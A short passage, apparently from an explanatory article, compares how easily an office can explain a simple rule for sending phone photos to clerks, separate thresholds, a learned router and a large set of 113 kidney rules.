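Fewer people can understand the result, too. Under the photo rule, the office can tell a customer that clerks check every phone photo. With separate thresholds, it has to explain why one photo waited for review and another didn't, and with a learned router, the staff may not know why. Large sets of readable rules have a similar problem because one kidney can match several of the 113 kidney rules.
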